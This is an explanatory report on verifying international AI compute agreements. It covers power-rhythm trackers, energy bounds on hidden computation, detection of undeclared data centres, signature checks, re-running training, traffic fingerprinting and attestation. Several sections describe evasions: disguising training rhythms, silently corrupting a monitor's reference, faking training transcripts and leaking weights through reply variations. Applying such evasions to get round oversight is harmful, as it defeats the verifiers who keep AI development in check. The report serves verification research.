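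A workload's purpose is even harder to detect. Harmless and dangerous questions of the same length pass through the same layers of a model, and the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no information about the words. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only some of their parts, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from which parts each token used. A verifier might be able to detect a forbidden purpose this way, but only by reading customers' conversations, which would remove the privacy that makes chip readings acceptable to cloud companies.

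## What power use reveals about a whole data centre

A power meter on the cable that feeds a data centre covers every chip inside, whereas a probe on a chip covers only that chip. The meter's readings also don't pass through the operator's software. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include such meters in one of six layers of verification that they want states to develop, partly because inspectors could add them to existing data centres. They also warn that this layer has unsolved technical problems. In late 2026 Kimpson and colleagues published two papers on what a power meter can show, one about the kind of work a site is doing and one about the amount.

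### Why a training site's power pulses

When chips train a model together, each chip first runs the forward and backward passes on its share of the data, which takes a lot of power. The chips then exchange gradients, which takes less power because much of their arithmetic circuitry sits idle. In synchronous training, the usual kind, no chip starts the next cycle until the exchange is complete, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

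In published measurements, this cycle lasts about one second. Computing takes up 55 to 80% of that time, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. By the earlier estimate, the chips in a run of 10²⁶ operations draw about 27 megawatts, so their power would fall by about 8 megawatts once a second. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

Inference is less regular. A server handles many requests together and adds or drops some at every step, so the steps vary. Separate servers also aren't synchronized. The combined fluctuation of *N* machines grows as *N* when they are synchronized, but only as √*N* when they fluctuate independently. For 10,000 machines, the synchronized fluctuation is 100 times larger.

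### Following a rhythm that drifts

Breaking the power readings down by frequency reveals a rhythm as a clear peak only if the rhythm is steady. In a real run, every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from tens of seconds to hours. The peak then spreads over many frequencies and disappears into the background.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a remedy from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Their detector, a Viterbi tracker, cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. In each slice it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for the path through the slices with the highest score,

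*V* = (1/36) × [Σ *L*(*kⱼ*, *j*) − Σ |*kⱼ* − *kⱼ*₋₁|]

where *kⱼ* is the frequency that the path takes in slice *j*, numbered from 1 to 23. *L* is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median in the same slice. The second sum subtracts one point for each step up or down between slices. A real rhythm that drifts slowly stays strong and loses few points, while a path through random noise has to jump about to find strong frequencies. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

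The researchers tested the tracker on simulated data centres. In the prohibited case, one large training run took 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the permitted case, inference replaced only the large run. They deliberately made the inference's power use fluctuate more than training's in the frequency range the tracker searched, but the fluctuations had no single steady frequency.

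With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of permitted five-minute windows, the tracker detected at least 96% of training windows, however much the rhythm drifted. A simple search for a fixed peak detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a whole cycle cancels out the rise and fall in power. An ordinary billing meter, which typically records totals every 15 minutes or more, would therefore be too slow, but the meter can be millions of times slower than the probes used on single chips.

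### What disguises cost the operator

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways to disguise a training run, which included disturbing the timing of the updates, moving the rhythm to another frequency, flattening the rise and fall in power, and mixing training with other work. The tracker detected training in at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings tested. It never missed a run diluted by other work, even when training used only 20% of the site's power.

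The tracker still detected 76% and 88% of windows in two of the three exceptions, and those settings made training on a real chip take more than 2.5 times as long. The third exception made the amount of work in each update extremely uneven. It hid 55% of windows without slowing the chips, and a variant hid 73%.

With uneven updates, the model learns less from the same amount of computing, because an update based on twice as much text isn't twice as useful. When the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights, the original form needed 267% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same loss, and the variant needed 93% more.

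A frontier run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can combine many windows. Simply counting alarms at the 1% rate would be a nuisance, because a day has 288 five-minute windows and a permitted site would produce about three false alarms. The researchers instead kept a running total for each site, starting at 1. After each window they multiplied it by

1 / (2√*p*)

where *p* is the share of permitted windows that would score at least as high. A window in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, and a perfectly ordinary one, with a *p* of 0.5, multiplies it by 0.71. On a permitted site these factors average 1, and the total has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, which is the point at which the alarm sounds. Three of 2,000 simulated permitted sites raised an alarm within a day, roughly as expected.

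Within six hours, this test caught every run that used the original form. For runs that used the variant, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. An operator would presumably prefer the variant, which is harder to catch and adds 93% overhead rather than 267%. If the overhead measured on such a tiny model held at frontier scale, a run of 10²⁶ operations using the variant would need about 73,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 38,000, but nobody knows whether it would hold.

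Waiting longer would not have helped much, because 25 of the 26 runs that went undetected all day left so little evidence that the running total wasn't growing. The 87% detection rate is also an average over runs with different rhythms, some much easier to catch than others, so it isn't the chance of catching an operator who has studied the detector.

### Other work with a steady rhythm

All these rates come from simulation. The training half uses a model that Ko and Zhu built to study power grid stability, with values taken from published measurements. Ko and Zhu could not check the model closely against real sites because companies keep recordings of their power use secret. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference half themselves, based on how serving software schedules requests, and have not compared it with any measured power use.

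The missing check on inference is the more serious weakness, because the false-alarm rate depends on it. The tracker detects a steady rhythm, whatever causes it, and some permitted work may well have one. The researchers mention servers that only process prompts, and bulk jobs such as running a model through a large set of test questions. One of the single-chip detectors flagged prompt processing, which is permitted, in every window. If a site did such work all day, the running total would keep growing and the verifier would get a confident false alarm.

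Hardware can add its own rhythms to a site's power use. An A100's power management produced one at roughly 0.3 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. A verifier could record such rhythms at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with their instruments, but each one it ignored would weaken the test. Equipment that smooths a site's demand for the grid could also flatten the signal before it reached the meter. The verifier would then need a meter between the chips and that equipment.

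If a rule permits training runs below a compute threshold, an alarm doesn't show whether a run exceeds it, because small and large runs can have the same rhythm of power use. The verifier also has to know how much computing took place.

### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

Every operation takes energy, so a meter might seem able to count operations. But the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, dated November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues measured it on an A100. In 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. Two jobs can therefore have the same energy reading:

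1 × 10¹⁸ operations × 2.2 picojoules = 2.2 million joules

2 × 10¹⁸ operations × 1.1 picojoules = 2.2 million joules

Across all the number formats tested, from 32-bit down to 8-bit, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

The paper expresses the resulting uncertainty as a single number,

β = (*C*hi − *C*lo) / *C*max

Here *C*lo and *C*hi are the smallest and largest amounts of computing consistent with the power reading, and *C*max is the amount the machine could do at full speed over the same period. *C*lo is the declared work, which the verifier is assumed to have confirmed by other means. β is therefore the largest share of the machine's capacity that hidden work could use while remaining consistent with the power reading, so a useful meter would bring β close to zero.

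Two things limit hidden work. It has to fit within the energy that honest work might have used, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the A100 measurements give approximately

β(*h*) = the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression rises with *h* because more declared work increases the uncertainty about its energy use. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when it isn't computing. The second expression falls with *h*, and it contains a 2 because an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. The worst case for the verifier is at *h* = 0.42, where both expressions equal 1.16.

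A β above 1 means that the meter could not rule out hidden operations exceeding the machine's entire capacity for declared work. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value least favourable to the verifier at once, which may be impossible in practice. So the researchers also ran pairs of real jobs that used equal energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is far too high for a meter to serve as an operation counter.

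The researchers then calculated how far extra knowledge would help. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| Power readings, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two language-model workloads they measured | 0.071 |
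| The chip stays warm, with its data loaded, throughout | 0.059 |

Reducing β to 0.34 requires the verifier to know how fast the operator's chips were running, because speed affects voltage, which affects energy. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking this is ready to use, and that without one, re-running the work would leave β at about 1. The lower figures also assume that the verifier's chips closely match the operator's. The figure of 0.059 is therefore a target for future equipment.

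They also considered a verifier who could assume that hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as serious training on an A100 probably would. That assumption alone would lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.66. It looks weaker for newer chips. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's database of AI data centres states that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format the A100 lacks.

Even a small β can allow a lot of hidden computing at a large site. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the A100 fractions applied to such a site, a β of 0.41 would allow about 3 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, and a β of 0.059 would allow about 5 × 10²⁵. This is only an illustration, since the researchers measured single chips and have no formula for a whole site. A building's meter would also measure the power used for cooling and lost in power conversion,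 which would probably make β larger.

### Two results from the same meter

In one paper, power readings reveal nearly all undisguised training, while in the other they barely limit hidden computing. These results are compatible because two jobs that use equal energy can draw power in completely different patterns over time. The tracker uses only the timing of the rises and falls, whereas β depends only on the total energy.

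The two tests also cover different kinds of hidden work. β allows for any operations, including multiplying zeros, which uses little energy and achieves nothing. The tracker looks only for synchronous training with a rhythm in the range it searches. A hidden training run that took up 41% of a site might not show in the energy total, but the tracker found undisguised runs with half that share of the power in simulations. Hidden inference could escape both tests.

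The rhythm of power use is the more useful evidence when a site is allowed to run only inference. If small training runs are also allowed, the rhythm could show the verifier that training was under way, but the verifier would have only a loose upper limit on its size.

### Finding data centres nobody has declared

A meter can't help at a site that the verifier doesn't know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, suggests that inspectors could probably find large ones, because satellite images show both the buildings and the transmission lines that supply them, and inspectors could compare declared clusters with chip makers' sales records. It adds that even a classified project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some stage.

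Epoch AI's database is the best public evidence of what open sources can find. Epoch AI starts from news, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It often gets the exact address from a building or air-quality permit. It can usually estimate the power demand of a site's computing equipment to within a factor of 1.4 by counting and measuring the cooling fans.

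On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%. The rest may be missing because the group concentrates on large, recent sites and started with the United States. But it found the sites in its database partly through permits and press releases, which a secret project would try to avoid. It also notes that some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

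Satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding unknown ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Its examples show how images can be used to check what companies said. The developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI's permits covered 15. The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

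In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how detection weakens as sites get smaller. They measure a site's size by the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
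| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten set their dividing line at 10 megawatts and acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis. In that analysis, a classifier that Joshua Clymer built for satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to locate the line precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal for a tool that would have to search whole countries.

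The classifier's test also involved no deliberate hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an operator could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The 38,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days fall within that range. A run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time needs only about 4,000 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably even if nobody were hiding them.

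Electricity records have a similar weakness, because a data centre that pays for its power stands out only if it is large. Officials found cryptocurrency miners because they were stealing electricity. An estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. But millions of ordinary commercial customers each use at least as much power as a 0.1-megawatt site. The verifier would also need the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state could block.

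Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that verifiers should mainly track chips. They think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and a determined state might accept the extra cost of splitting a training run among them. Chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories can make the advanced ones. Most data centres don't contain AI chips, so inspecting them all would waste effort and intrude on sensitive government networks.

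Sales records already account for most of these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them. They estimate that about a million are unaccounted for, because much of the remainder belongs to known but smaller buyers. That is a very loose limit on hidden computing, since a million H100s could do 26 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

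Building a hidden site may be easier to detect than running one. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied an extreme case, a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They expect that satellites could rarely detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. But the operator would need large pressure vessels, which only 14 to 17 countries can readily make, and ships from a worldwide cable-laying fleet of about 60. Repairs would also be difficult, because today's underwater data centres have to be brought to the surface before anyone can fix them. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was interrupted about every three hours.

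Teague and colleagues think underground sites, or sites on land that look like other industry, are more likely hiding places. Nobody in these studies tested a search on a deliberately hidden site, so the public evidence includes no detection rate for the case that would matter most under a treaty. Intelligence agencies may do better with informants and intercepted communications, but they don't publish their results.

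The search would be easier if a treaty body could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to look only for chips made before the agreement began. Because about a million of those chips are already unaccounted for, the starting inventory would be the weakest part of the system.

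## Checking that only declared work was run

Operators can be required to declare every job they run on chips that a verifier knows about. The verifier then checks the machines' activity against that list. Any other activity breaks the duty to declare, whatever it turns out to be, so the verifier doesn't have to recognise everything forbidden. Requiring declarations avoids the difficulty that Sommer and Paxson described in intrusion detection, where nobody could record everything that innocent users might do. Kimpson points out that an agreement can make the list of permitted behaviour complete by requiring operators to declare everything.

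Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier must establish that the declared jobs ran as described, that they comply with the rules, and that no other jobs ran on declared or hidden machines. An operator trying to conceal a violation will exploit the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as reliable as that check.

### Comparing a chip with recordings of its permitted work

In November 2026 Kimpson tested whether a chip's current draw can show that it ran only declared work. In this method, which Kimpson calls a signature check, the verifier first gets temporary access to the operator's hardware and records the current drawn by permitted jobs. The verifier then monitors the same chips and raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles those recordings. Unlike classifiers that learn from examples of training workloads, a signature check needs examples only of permitted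 work, so the verifier doesn't have to guess which disguises an operator might use.

The test used 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from one H200 GPU. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Software reduced each five-second window to 25 numbers that describe the pattern of the current but not its overall strength. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, then scored each window. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and the fewer splits it takes to separate a window from the rest, the more unusual that window is.

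The alarm threshold was the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of permitted work. Single odd windows are common, so the monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five classes of disguise. Kimpson also hid short episodes of training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, but in 47 of them an alarm was already sounding when the training began. For the other 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

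The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 8.35 of those hours. The 28 minutes of inference set off no alarms, but so short a test can't rule out a true rate as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would be too many at a large site. If each of the 38,000 H100s in a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 4,300 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating anything.

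An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. Calculations unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, and a higher score was not stronger evidence of training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which requires inspectors to ask questions but does not establish a violation.

Kimpson tested only one chip and a small language model, with 168 million weights, and his simulated operator never adapted its disguises to the detector. He did not test LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest disguise for earlier detectors. A real operator might serve dozens of models under varying demand, and the verifier would need recordings of all that work over several days. A reference drawn from about four minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

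### Loud and silent failure

The check can fail if its reference, the set of recordings that defines permitted work, is bad. Kimpson distinguishes two such failures. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training but, like a good monitor, raises no alarms on permitted work.

Leaving a permitted job out of the reference normally causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson's reference contained only text generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but inspectors would soon notice the problem and could record the missing work.

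A silent failure can start with an honest mistake. The model learns what permitted work looks like from some of the recordings, and others are used to set the alarm threshold. If a job appears only in the threshold recordings, the model scores it as unusual and the threshold rises to accommodate it. In one test of this kind, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. An operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose by running training while the verifier was recording, because the monitor would then accept training as normal.

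Kimpson recommends that the verifier control the recording and then test the monitor on known training workloads. In his experiment, a working monitor flagged all of this training, while the silent one flagged 0.17%. A monitor can still pass an easy test and miss training that looks more like permitted work, so the test has to resemble what the operator might hide. Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar problem. Comparing a warhead with a template proves little unless they know the template is genuine.

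Even a perfect match shows only that the chip did the kind of work the operator declared. The verifier has to repeat some of the work to tell an approved model from a retrained copy.

### Re-running some of the work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how a verifier could do this for training. The operator keeps a transcript of each run, which contains its settings, its data in the order used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. At random moments, each chip also saves a hash of the weights in its memory. The hash identifies those weights because finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. An inspector who later examines a chip can demand the transcript that accounts for the weights it held.

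Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training. Shavit therefore builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The verifier picks a checkpoint *W*ᵢ, repeats the next *k* weight updates on the recorded data, and compares the result, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the operator's next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if

‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The small tolerance ε is needed because chips do not produce exactly the same result every time.

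The verifier needs to check only a sample. If a share *p* of the operator's records is false and the verifier picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of records that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
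| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 96% |

The 96% figure comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They point out that the result does not depend on the total number of records, so a few thousand checks can be enough even for a very large site. A large hidden run is also easy to find this way because it requires many false records. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s used 38,000 of them for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations and declared something else. If each record covered the same amount of chip time, 38% of the records would be false, and ten checks would include at least one false record 99% of the time.

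The verifier still has to recognise a false record after picking it. If re-running exposed only half of the false records picked, the 96% in the table would fall to 80%. Honest records can also fail to reproduce. If one in 1,000 did, the verifier would have to resolve about three false alarms in 3,200 checks.

Researchers have published ways to fake transcripts that pass the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit considers his version of the problem harder, because the operator knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on a fake than on the training itself. Baker and colleagues therefore want evidence that nobody could have produced the transcript without doing the training. For example, the verifier can require the run to start from verifiably random weights and use its data in a verifiably random order. It can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the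 text the model had supposedly just seen.

Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments and have not proved that any of them will stop new kinds of fake. An operator also cannot fix the order of the data in advance for reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for frontier models.

Inference is easier to repeat. The verifier can re-run a random sample of users' requests and compare the replies. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. In 2026 DeepSeek published software designed to give identical results regardless of how requests are grouped, apparently with little loss of speed.

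A check can also cover just a small part of a model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to adapt a model that the customers cannot inspect. The company records intermediate results at the boundaries between blocks of layers and gives the customer hashes of these results. The customer then chooses which layers and training steps to check, and a trusted execution environment repeats only that part of the computation.

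These checks require somewhere to re-run the work. Few operators would hand their weights and training data to a rival government, so Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the operator controls what information leaves, ideally little more than "pass" or "fail". The cluster may also need the same type of chip as the operator's, because simulating one AI chip on other hardware can take about 10,000 times as much computing. Scher and Thiergart think mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

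If the two sides could build such a cluster, the verifier could enforce rules that it can't enforce using power readings. It could search the training data for biological sequences or test the finished model for dangerous abilities, without seeing the data or the model. These checks would catch an operator who had accurately declared a prohibited job, hoping nobody would look closely.

Checking records cannot reveal a job that the operator left off the list. Shavit would have inspectors examine randomly chosen chips for saved hashes that do not match any transcript. In his example, an owner has 100,000 H100s, each of which saves a hash every ten days on average. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would occupy about 4,000 of the chips. Inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of finding evidence of the run within 30 days of its end. For the same chance, inspectors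 would need to examine 771 chips a year for a run of about 10²⁵ operations, and about 24,000 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

These figures assume that the chips record their weights accurately, which depends on hardware attestation. They cover runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because weights saved before a run crosses the limit are not evidence of a violation. The steep rise for smaller runs matters more now that developers can train some frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

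### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Records are more convincing if the operator cannot rewrite them later. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues proposed a device that would hash all the data entering or leaving a cluster. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the data. The verifier could later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. The facility would then rerun the declared work and check whether the output matched.

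Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends and can check it. The device also overwrites parts of messages that could carry hidden data, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little. When it needs a random number, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

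The device is meant to make it infeasible to get a hidden job's results out, but it does not stop the job from running. It would be most effective against someone who wanted to train a model secretly and use it elsewhere, because the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they probably cannot block very small messages, so a hidden job that produced only a short answer could still be useful to the operator.

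The largest gap is in the replies that the declared models send to users. The verifier has to tolerate slight variations in these replies, and an operator could use the variations to send out hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits this way. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly reproducible would close most of this gap.

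Nobody has yet built the device. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the cluster had no other outside connection, including by radio.

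Devices inside the cluster could monitor the traffic between chips, and therefore the training itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing all the traffic from one device would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the device could keep only samples. Monitoring every link between chips would also require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the traffic instead. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links within each group but very slow links to everything else, which could carry text but not training gradients. This would need physical access but only minor changes to existing technology, and the verifier would not have to see any code. However, the limit would have to be far below the speed of an ordinary internet connection, because Covenant-72B's participants trained their model over such connections.

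### Counting the chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting argument that does not require the verifier to explain every second of a cluster's activity. The operator registers its chips' work, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 82 million of them, or 38%. The verifier can therefore rule out such a run by confirming how just over 62% of the chip-hours were used. For a limit of 10²⁵ operations, it has to confirm more than 96%, and for 10²⁴, more than 99.6%. This method is much better suited to high compute thresholds than to low ones.

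Even after confirming a job, the verifier has to work out how many chip-hours it should have taken. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

Efficiency is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. If the verifier assumes 34% but the operator achieves 50%, declared work that seems to fill all 216 million chip-hours would take only 147 million. The remaining 69 million would be enough for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations, which needs about 56 million at 50% efficiency.

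The verifier could guard against this by assuming 50% from the start. But an honest operator that achieved only 34% would then appear to have 69 million missing chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators run their work more efficiently, possibly with compensation. Efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job and the hardware, so the estimate is probably too rough for a site with varied work. An operator could also exaggerate how much computing its declared jobs required. The verifier can look for duplicate jobs and pointless calculations, though the pointless calculations may be hard to spot.

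Another method counts a chip-hour as explained only if the chip's physical readings match those expected from a confirmed job. Kimpson's signature check is an early test of this idea on one chip. Kimpson and colleagues also used power readings to derive a limit on hidden operations. This limit could help too, but mainly if the verifier can re-run the declared work. The accounting therefore depends on some of the same equipment as the other checks, including the trusted cluster.

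### What the operator has to provide

| Method | Access for the verifier | Records from the operator | Trusted place to re-run work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Sensors at the chips and control over the reference recordings | A list of every permitted job | Not needed |
| Re-running declared work | Physical inspection of some chips, in Shavit's scheme | Training data, settings and checkpoints, or users' requests and replies | Essential |
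| Traffic fingerprinting | A device on every external link and inspections for other connections | All traffic that the device has hashed | Needed for later checks |
| Chip-hour accounting | A count of the chips and meters that show when they are active | A complete register of jobs | Needed to confirm the jobs |

An operator could refuse any of this. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A government can impose that rule on companies in its own country, but a rival state would have to agree to it. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles in exchange for assurance about American ones. An AI data centre also holds trade secrets and users' conversations, so its owner may demand stronger protection against spying.

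Some declared chips may also go unmonitored. AI chips can run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit thought in 2023 that some chips would need exemptions until verifiers could reliably tell such jobs from large training runs. His guarantee covers only the chips the operator lets the verifier monitor.

None of these methods can examine chips that the operator never declared. Shavit accepts that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs his system can reliably detect, and about a million H100 equivalents are already unaccounted for.

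Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to look for both hidden sites and false declarations. Large AI projects have involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, named 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and Baker and colleagues expect projects to need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

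## Hardware attestation: what it proves and what it concedes

Shavit's inspectors rely on chips to record their own weights accurately, even though the suspect owns the chips. Attestation could justify that reliance. An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, and an operator can't forge one without the chip's secret key. A verifier could use attestations to learn what software is on a chip instead of inferring it from supply current or power swings.

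### From secret key to signed report

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, often by blowing microscopic fuses, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

When the chip starts up, it measures its software, which means computing a hash of each layer before running it. A small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip runs first. It hashes the next layer and adds the result to a register, a small memory that later software can add to but not overwrite. The next layer then does the same for the one above it. Each addition follows the rule

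*R*new = *H*(*R*old, *H*(*S*))

where *S* is the software about to start, *H* is the hash function and *R* is the content of the register. The final value depends on every layer and on the order in which they started. An altered layer can't remove itself from the record, because the layer below hashed it before it ran.

The verifier then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the register's value. This means an operator can't reuse a report from a day when the machine was doing permitted work, as it could with ordinary telemetry.

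Finally, the verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and looks for the register's value on a list of accepted values. It can calculate that list in advance by hashing the approved software. Changing a single character in any layer gives a different value, so the verifier needs only an exact match and no classifier. Honest operators can still fail the check if they install an update before the verifier has added the new value to the list.

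Measurement covers the software as it was when it started. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, isolated from the rest of the machine, so that the operator's other programs cannot change it afterwards. Many chips also have secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, but an outsider still needs attestation for evidence of what ran.

### What a valid report establishes

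A valid attestation report shows which code a particular, genuine device had loaded, but not what the operator used that code for. PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI, contains functions for both training and inference. An operator could use it to train a model on Monday and serve users on Tuesday, and the library's hash would be the same on both days. The script and data that the library reads after it starts would be different.

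A verifier can narrow this gap by requiring the measurement to include the script, or by approving only a serving program without code for computing gradients or updating weights. Somebody then has to read that program once and approve it. A list of approved programs avoids the undecidable problem because, as Pérez-Acle proved, a gatekeeper doesn't have to admit every harmless program.

Attestation could also distinguish an approved model from a retrained copy, which no study of chip signals attempted. If the approved program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the report, changing even one weight will produce a hash that doesn't match the approved model's. A report could show that a particular content filter was running, but not whether the filter works or what users asked.

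Each report covers one device at one time. A verifier would need regular reports from every chip at a site and a reliable list of the chips that should be reporting.

### Proposals for AI chips

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They proposed that AI chips include a security module that would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. Many chips already had some of the necessary features, but Aarne, Fist and Withers thought these needed strengthening before anyone relied on them against a hostile owner.

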